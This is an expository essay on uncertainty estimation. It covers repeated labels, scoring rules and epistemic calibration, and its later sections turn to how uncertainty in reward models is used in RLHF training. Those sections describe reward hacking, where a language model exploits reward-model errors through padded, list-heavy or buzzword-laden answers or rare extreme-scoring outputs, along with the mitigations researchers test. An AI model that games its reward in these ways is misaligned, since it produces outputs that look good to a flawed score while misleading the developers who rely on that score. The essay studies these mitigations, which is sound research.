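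Two labels per scan are sometimes enough to estimate the aleatoric part. One measure of aleatoric uncertainty is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Two labels for the same scan disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the group's average on this measure is twice its rate of disagreement. Entropy isn't a simple polynomial, so estimating it accurately takes more labels.

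The theorem covers groups of inputs, not individual ones. A predictor that gave every scan in a hospital the same distribution could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which patient gets a cast. An agent that took B's spread from such a predictor would learn how much variation there is among the options the predictor can't tell apart, but nothing specific to B. The guarantee also applies only to the population the labels came from, so it doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs.

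Collecting enough labels may be hard. Ahdritz and colleagues propose sorting inputs into groups and recording the distribution of label sets in each group. With two yes-or-no labels per scan, their formula implies that about 1,000 scans per group are enough to estimate the distribution of label pairs to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. With ten possible answers and ten labels per input, the formula gives nearly 13 million inputs per group. Repeated labels are impossible for some questions, such as a patient's health outcome, which happens only once.

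These figures are worst cases, and the method worked with much less data in an experiment on CIFAR-10H, which adds at least 50 people's labels to each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers sorted the photographs into 100 groups by the network's most probable answer and its confidence, and used half of the photographs for calibration, or about 50 per group. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept getting more accurate as labels were added, well beyond two per photograph. The photographs with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in close-up, and people recognised them easily. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were generally blurred or ambiguous, although one was a seemingly clear picture of somebody holding a cat.

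### Why no loss rewards an honest spread

The right training method can produce honest probabilities from single labels, and it would be convenient if the same were true of spreads. To see why it works for probabilities, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reports r, and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. The expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r², which is smallest when r = 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule, and networks learn probabilities by minimising such penalties, or losses.

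Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss does the same for second-order distributions. They conclude that there seems to be none. The main difficulty follows from the same linearity that made the spread irrelevant to a single bet. Let L(Q, y) be the loss for reporting a distribution Q when the outcome is y, which is either 1 or 0. If the forecaster's own distribution has mean m, the expected loss of reporting Q is

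m × L(Q, 1) + (1 − m) × L(Q, 0)

The expected loss depends on the forecaster's belief only through its mean. Two forecasters with the same mean but different spreads therefore have the same expected loss for every possible report. The same report is best for both, so no loss function can give both of them a reason to reveal their spreads.

The losses used in practice can reward a false spread. Engineers often average an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. With squared error, a report with mean r and variance v has a loss of (y − r)² + v when the outcome is y. Any spread raises the loss, so the best report has none, however unsure the forecaster is. To prevent this, designers add a penalty for reports that are too narrow. The strength of that penalty determines the spread, which explains why training settings have so much influence on evidential networks.

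Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger result, that for two broad classes of loss an honest report isn't even tied for best. This seems too strong for one of those classes. Squared error applied to the mean of the report meets their stated conditions, and under that loss an honest report ties with every other report that has the same mean. But a loss that produces such a tie still doesn't train a network to report the right spread.

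They suggest that the failure occurs because the loss compares a distribution over probabilities with an outcome, never with a probability. A single input has only one true probability, so no sample of true probabilities could exist. They infer that learning at the second level has to start from a prior, which then affects how much uncertainty the model outputs. Repeated labels help in the X-ray example because the question there is how the chance of a yes, which is fixed for each scan, varies across the scans that the model treats alike.

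### Scoring several predictions at once

A loss can depend on the spread if it applies to several outcomes together. A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of outcomes, such as the four possible pairs of labels from two doctors reading a scan. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who thinks all the 50% scans are ambiguous gives each pair a probability of 1/4 and always loses 1.39 nats. One who thinks they are all clear loses 0.69 nats when the doctors agree and an infinite amount when they don't. On single labels, both forecasters always lose 0.69 nats.

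Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, used this idea to compare methods. They generated random classification problems with two possible labels, trained each method on a sample from each problem, and scored its predictions for one new input at a time and for ten together. The scores show how far each method fell short of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities:

| Method | One label | Ten labels together |
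|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Bayesian network, Monte Carlo sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods performed almost equally on single labels, but on ten labels, deep ensembles and dropout did no better than a single network with no second-order uncertainty. Ensembles improved a lot with a fixed random function added to each member's output, which makes members differ more where data are scarce. Monte Carlo sampling performed best but took orders of magnitude more computation.

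The methods' joint scores on ten labels also correlated strongly with how well they made decisions in a problem like the slot machine with an untried arm, while their scores on single labels did not correlate significantly. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* later reported a similar correlation between joint scores and performance.

Joint scoring doesn't need repeated labels for the same input, but it needs many instances of the unknown quantity. Someone who tosses one of the gambler's coins thousands of times will learn that coin's chance of heads, but not whether a spread of 0.045 was right for the gambler's coins in general. Checking the spread would take many coins from the same basement. The testbed can supply as many problems as its users want, but an engineer with one dataset has only one. The random test inputs may also be too unrelated for one input's label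 to help predict another's, especially when each input has many features. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) deals with this by drawing each batch of test inputs from just two points, so that the same inputs recur. With this change, results on artificial problems closely matched results on real data.

### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion that needs only one label per input. A second-order predictor of a yes-or-no outcome is epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that get the same second-order distribution, the outcome's frequency equals that distribution's mean. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which pools all inputs with the same mean.

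Hoarau then proves that the spread of an epistemically calibrated predictor carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean carries. Suppose a model gives two groups of scans the same mean, 70%, but a narrow spread for one group and a wide spread for the other. If the model is epistemically calibrated, 70% of the patients in each group need a cast, so knowing the spread as well as the mean doesn't help predict whether a patient needs one. An expected-utility maximiser making a single choice could ignore the spread for a similar reason.

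The theorem also provides a test. If only 60% of the patients in the wide group needed a cast, the spread would help predict who needs one, and the model should have used it to lower its mean for those patients to 60%. The 70% would be a raw estimate, not yet corrected for the model's unreliability.

However, the criterion doesn't test whether the spread is the right size. A model that described every fair coin as an even mix of two-headed and two-tailed coins would pass, because the mean of its distribution is 0.5 and half the tosses land heads. Tossing each coin twice would show that the model fails second-order calibration.

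The proposed error measure has the same limitation. For each group, it compares the predictor's variance v with the average squared distance between the sampled predictions φ and the observed frequency r. If the predictions have mean m, that average is

average of (r − φ)² = (r − m)² + v

Subtracting v leaves (r − m)², so the spread cancels out. In its ideal form, the measure is the squared error of the mean within finer groups than usual. Doubling all of a predictor's spreads would not change its score, as long as its means and groups stayed the same.

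In practice the groups are approximate, which brings back some of the spread. Hoarau sorts inputs with similar predictions into 100 bins and averages each ensemble member's predictions within a bin, which smooths away some of the disagreement between members. On ten yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10, such as telling trucks from everything else, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had errors of about 0.01 or less. DropConnect, which switches off connections instead of units, had a lower error still. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error of about 0.04. Binning probably caused most of that, because the forest's ordinary calibration error was at most 0.04 and would contribute less than 0.002 when squared. Bayesian logistic regression had errors close to zero on nine tasks and 0.24 on trucks.

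### Three tests with different winners

Most researchers judge epistemic estimates indirectly, by whether they are useful for some task. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) checked whether the choice of task matters. They compared 14 methods on datasets where many people had labelled each image. They used the repeated labels to estimate regret, which is how much worse a model's prediction for an image is than the best possible prediction. One task was predicting regret, because a good epistemic estimate should be high for images with high regret. The others were detecting unfamiliar images and active learning, where the model chooses which images people should label next.

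On CIFAR-10H, four of the methods ranked as follows out of 14:

| Method | Regret | Unfamiliar images, similar | Unfamiliar images, very different | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DDU | 5 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 4 | 9 | 13 | 14 |

DDU measures how close an image's internal features are to those of the training images. The regret ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the active-learning ranking and 0.04 with the detection of very different images. Random variation in training doesn't explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two training runs correlated at 0.93.

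The tasks give conflicting results because each has a different ideal score. For detecting unfamiliar images, it is how much more common an image is outside the training population than inside it, which does not depend on the model's errors. For active learning, it is how much labelling an image would improve the model overall, while regret concerns only the model's error on that image. On seven of the datasets, choosing which images to label by their true regret was generally no better than choosing at random, although it worked better on a set of faces that people had labelled by apparent age.

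The evidential network's first place also needs qualification, because the regret score measures only how well a method orders its own errors, and this network had larger errors to order. It was right about 90% of the time, against 96% for the deep ensemble, and its unadjusted regret was the highest of all 14 methods. When Paplhám and colleagues measured regret by squared error instead of log loss, the network dropped to 13th. Its epistemic and aleatoric estimates also ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.999, so it had hardly separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

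An agent comparing options should care most about the regret test. Active learning more closely matches the problem of deciding which option to investigate.

### Repeated labels for values

For a value judgment, a label could be one person's answer to whether a policy is better than the present arrangement. Two answers are independent if, once the policy and the standard for judging it are fixed, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. Independence is hard to arrange because a judge who remembers her last answer will probably repeat it, and one who has heard a colleague's opinion may adopt it. Copied answers always match, so they make ambiguous cases look clear. Researchers could reduce copying by leaving months between questions, rewording them, or keeping the judges apart.

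It also matters whether the second answer comes from the same person. Suppose half of all answers favour a policy. Everybody may be torn, or there may be two firm camps of equal size:

| | Two different people agree | One person agrees with her earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 100% |

This is the same problem as in the X-ray example, with people in place of scans. To distinguish these cases, the researchers need two answers from each person. Two answers per policy from different people aren't enough, however many policies the researchers ask about.

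Suppose people split into two firm camps over a health ministry's policy that affects animals. If doctors split over whether a bone needs a cast, at least one camp would be wrong, and the disagreement would be evidence of how often doctors make mistakes. But the camps in the policy dispute may be applying different standards correctly, for example because one gives animal suffering more weight. The ministry could survey 1,000 people, find that 60% favour its policy, and know that figure to within a few percentage points. A larger survey would make the estimate more precise without making the ministry any surer how much animal suffering matters. A model trained on the survey could be perfectly calibrated about what people will say and have almost no epistemic uncertainty left, even though the ministry still didn't know how much weight to give animal suffering.

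Agreement doesn't show that an answer is right either, because people can share a mistake. Ahdritz et al. and Paplhám et al. both treat the distribution of people's labels as the truth. That is reasonable for predicting what people will call a photograph. Doing the same for values assumes that the right answer is whatever people would say.

Some uncertainty about values can be tested without that assumption. *From Predictions to Decisions* describes a service that recommends two films to a customer who is equally likely to be one of two types. One type is almost certain to enjoy film 1, and the other film 2. Films 3 and 4 have the highest average chance of being enjoyed, at 62% each. Recommending those two leaves a chance of more than 10% that the customer likes neither, while recommending films 1 and 2 almost guarantees that the customer likes at least one. The service is unsure of the customer's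 standard, but it can check that uncertainty because it has many customers, each of whom can rate several films.

The ministry has no such population to sample from when it asks which of two moral theories is true, so it can't check a credence of 0.6 in one of them against outcomes. It can, however, test predictions about judgment. It could ask a model what an ethics panel will conclude after a month's study, put each question to two panels that don't communicate, and compare the pairs of verdicts with the model's spread. If everyone accepts a panel's considered verdict as the standard, this comparison measures the model's error against that standard, but it can't show whether the panels are right.

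## What happens when a reward model's uncertainty is used in training?

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. If the reward model also provides an error bar for each score, developers can lower the scores of answers whose scores are uncertain. An expected-utility maximiser would have no reason to lower expected values that already account for its uncertainty. But a reward model's scores are raw estimates, and training favours the answers with the highest scores.

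### How training exploits errors

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the developers adjust its weights until this formula fits the choices:

P(y is preferred to z) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

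The language model then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training maximises

average score − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. At the exact optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. With β = 0.25, a lead of 0.5 makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before.

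Training multiplies errors in the same way, which makes it a case of the optimizer's curse with a vast number of options. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the loss from using an imperfect reward model depends on e^(error/β). An answer overrated by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight it should if β is 1, and about 55 times if β is 0.25.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the damage by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train other reward models, then scored the answers that came from optimizing against those models. As training increases the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of KL and then falls, while the trained reward model's score keeps rising. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably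 improve the gold score at any given KL, so its main use is to stop training from going too far. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have often taken the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence its training data can support.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starts. They tried three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is a number the developer chooses. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people.

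The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles beat a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, choosing answers by the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the gold score, but this did not happen with the two cautious rules.

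In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent a fall in the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably worse. Disagreement among the ensemble's members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when training used the mean, but rose by only 20% with the variance penalty.

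Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results using comparisons made by people. They trained a language model from scratch five times and made five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data. But when two reward models from different copies scored the same 16 answers, they gave different answers the top score more than half the time.

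This variety helped in a test on summaries. Answers chosen by an ensemble built from different copies beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from a single copy and 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

Comparisons determine only the differences between a member's scores, so one member's scores can all be much lower than the others'. The worst-member rule would then use that member alone. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulled scores towards zero.

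Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality, and became short and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Every reward model scored these changes as improvements, so the variance in their scores didn't reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model's outputs had moved so far from the reward models' training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

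Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove such errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, training on its mean approaches the result of training on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. If that average is biased, the bias remains. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, but the constant in their bound can reach about 36 million when scores lie between −2 and 2 and β = 0.25, so the theorem guarantees very little for an ensemble of five.

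### One formula with two signs

Coste and colleagues chose λ by experiment, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derive it from β in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). They replace an answer's score with a probability distribution p over its reward. Suppose p is a bell curve with mean μ and error bar σ.

Their worst-case derivation uses an idea from robust control, which aims for decisions that still work if the model behind them is somewhat wrong. Imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay β for each unit of KL between them. The answer's effective reward is

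min over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q from p)]

The adversary does best by multiplying p by e^(−r/β) and rescaling. For a bell curve, the product is proportional to

exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) − r/β)

This is another bell curve with the same error bar, and its mean is μ − σ²/β. The KL between two bell curves with the same error bar is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/(2β²). The adversary therefore pays σ²/(2β), and the total is

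effective reward = μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β)

The optimistic derivation starts from the factor e^(r/β), by which training multiplies an answer's probability. It treats this factor as proportional to the chance that the answer is optimal, and averages it over the possible rewards. For a bell curve the average is e^(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

effective reward = μ + σ²/(2β)

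Uncertainty now helps because the factor rises more steeply as the reward increases. With β = 1, a reward that is equally likely to be 1 or 3 has an average factor of 11.4, while a certain reward of 2 has a factor of 7.4.

The same uncertainty can therefore raise or lower an answer's score, and expected utility supports neither adjustment. The KL penalty in ordinary training doesn't depend on the reward, so averaging the objective over p replaces the reward with its mean, μ. Subtracting a term for uncertainty comes from the imagined adversary, and the formula behind it is the smooth model of ambiguity aversion with φ(r) = −e^(−r/β). Adding a term comes from treating e^(r/β) as a probability.

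A penalty may still be useful if μ is a raw estimate, since training selects overrated answers. But the usual correction would pull each estimate towards what the developers expected beforehand, which could raise low scores as well as reduce high ones. The size of the penalty is also partly a convention. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the penalty on the adversary and the KL penalty in training, but say the two values need not be equal.

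### The three rules as special cases

For any distribution, the worst-case formula is

effective reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

The rules that Coste and colleagues tried are special cases or approximations of this formula. If β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, and the formula gives the mean. If β is close to zero, changes carry almost no penalty, and the formula gives the lowest member's score. If the distribution is normal, the formula gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

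Suppose four members of an ensemble score an answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Worst-case formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −23.40 |

The two columns agree when β is large. When β is small, the variance penalty lowers the answer's score far below −1, although no member scored it that low. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify that score. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores reveal little about a distribution beyond its mean and variance.

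### Two answers and five reward models

Even the variance is hard to estimate from five scores. Suppose β is 0.25 and a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A has a mean reward of 2 and an error bar of 0.5, and answer B has a mean of 1.6 and an error bar of 0.1. Their effective rewards are as follows:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Worst case | 2 − 0.25/0.5 = 1.50 | 1.6 − 0.01/0.5 = 1.58 |
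| Optimistic | 2 + 0.25/0.5 = 2.50 | 1.6 + 0.01/0.5 = 1.62 |

Only the worst-case reading favours B, and developers have to estimate the variances it uses. For a normal distribution, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from K ensemble members is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% with five members. If the ensemble underestimates A's variance by 71%, it gets 0.073 instead of 0.25, which raises A's score to 2 − 0.073/0.5 ≈ 1.85 and puts A ahead of B. Training would then multiply A's probability by three times as much as B's, whereas with the correct variances it would multiply B's by 1.4 times as much as A's.

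A much smaller error would also reverse the choice, because A overtakes B whenever A's estimated variance is below 0.21. If the scores are normally distributed, about half of all five-member ensembles will estimate a variance that low, even if they get everything else right. The developers would need about 200 members to reduce the chance to 5%.

The variance estimates are right on average, but training favours answers that score well after the uncertainty penalty, including those where the ensemble members happen to agree too closely. The optimizer's curse therefore affects the variance estimates as well as the scores.

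Developers could include their doubt about the error bar in the formula. Suppose they think A's variance is equally likely to be 0.07 or 0.43, which still averages 0.25. A's worst-case reward then falls from 1.50 to 1.30, and its optimistic reward rises from 2.50 to 2.70. In both cases, doubt about the size of the error moves the reward further in the direction the error bar already moved it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

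The effective reward stays finite when the variance has two possible values. If the developers estimate the variance from only a few scores, the reward may instead follow a Student-t distribution. The average of e^(−r/β) is then infinite, so every answer has a worst-case reward of minus infinity, much as expected utility diverged when the error bar was unknown. For heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest a score based on quantiles, such as the average of the worst few per cent of possible rewards.

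Heavy tails can also make the KL penalty ineffective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the original model's scores have a heavy tail, another model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If the tail comes from errors in the reward model, the new model's answers may be no better than the original's.

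Suppose the probability that an ordinary answer scores above t is 1/t³. A model that behaves normally 99% of the time and gives an answer scoring about 1,000 the other 1% raises its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead gives an answer scoring a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is the same and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases, because extreme scores are much rarer.

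Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty can make the average true value of answers as high as you like, if true value has no upper limit and the errors have light tails and are independent of it. They accept that independence probably fails in practice. The extra-long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found are a likely example, since the padding that raised their scores may also have made them worse.

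To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The models' scores mostly looked like bell curves, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 and produce a KL divergence of about 13, so this exploit was not worthwhile. These tests suggest, but don't prove, that the errors had light tails, and other reward models may differ. Developers can rule out the problem by capping scores.

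A variance penalty can catch an extreme score that only one ensemble member gives. Suppose four members score an answer at 0 and the fifth scores it at 1,000. The mean is 200, so training on the mean would strongly favour the answer. The variance is 160,000, so even a small variance penalty would outweigh the mean.

### Comparing the error bars themselves

Most researchers who use uncertain reward models choose one method and check only whether the final language model improves. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the uncertainty estimates directly. It covers four methods:

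- An ensemble of 20 small networks that all use the same fixed language model's representation of an answer.
- An ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the language model itself.
- Monte Carlo dropout, with 20 runs for each answer.
- A Bayesian linear layer, which puts a bell curve over the weights that turn the representation into a score.

Each method gives every answer an interval of possible scores. A prediction about which answer people preferred counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 110 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and makes two of its ten mistakes confidently. Its score is

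40/(100 + 0.2 × 10) − 2/(10 + 0.2 × 100) ≈ 0.33

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons than when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

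*RewardUQ* also checks whether the intervals are calibrated, but that check penalises a bound only if the observed frequency of preferences falls outside it. An interval wide enough to allow any probability would therefore incur no penalty. The main measure discourages such wide intervals by rewarding confidence, but neither measure shows whether an interval has the right width for a particular answer, which the variance penalty requires. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which method would produce the best language model.

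### Uncertainty penalties in recent training experiments

Ensembles take a lot of compute because developers have to train and run several reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes AdvPO, which needs less because it estimates uncertainty from one reward model's internal representations. But AdvPO requires the reward model's training data, which developers who use somebody else's model may not have.

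Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need only the reward model and the answers. In the training method they use, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so an error does most harm if it reverses the sign. For each answer, Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse it:

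Δ = |advantage| / (distance between the answer's representation and the group's average)

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to allow for. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1 but are at distances of 2 and 10 from the average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the nearer answer keeps 80% of its advantage and the farther one keeps none. If Δ is smaller than ε, the factor is negative, which reverses the direction of the training update.

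Ono and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, the ensemble variance penalty, AdvPO and a method that changes how the reward model is trained. They tested the methods on summarising posts and following instructions, with a gold reward model as the judge. Their method had the highest win rate in most settings. They argue that methods with a single adversary for the whole group are too uniformly pessimistic, because some scores in the group are much more reliable than others.

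Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also adjust each answer separately in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. In their example, the prompt asked for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scored 8, but a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scored 20 and raised the average of the four answers to 9. Training subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gave the good answer −0.15 and the long one +1.66. Training on these numbers would have made the good answer less likely.

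Their reward model predicts a range of ratings for each answer, and answers with a wide range have less influence on training. On three datasets, models trained this way exploited the reward model's errors less and gave better answers than models trained the ordinary way. A range can be wide because ratings vary or because the reward model is uncertain, so the method may also discount answers that people are known to disagree about. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) deliberately discounts rewards both when people disagree and when the model is uncertain.

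Pan and colleagues prove that their ranges contain the true rating as often as intended, but the proof requires new answers to come from the same distribution as the answers used to set the ranges. Training changes the distribution of new answers, so the guarantee can fail for unfamiliar answers, where developers need it most.

The gold-model experiments have a different limitation, because the gold model both supplies the labels and scores the results. Apart from any random noise that researchers add, the labels are therefore correct by definition. Such experiments can show that a penalty helps when a reward model has learned imperfectly from good judgments, but not whether it helps when people consistently prefer the wrong answer.
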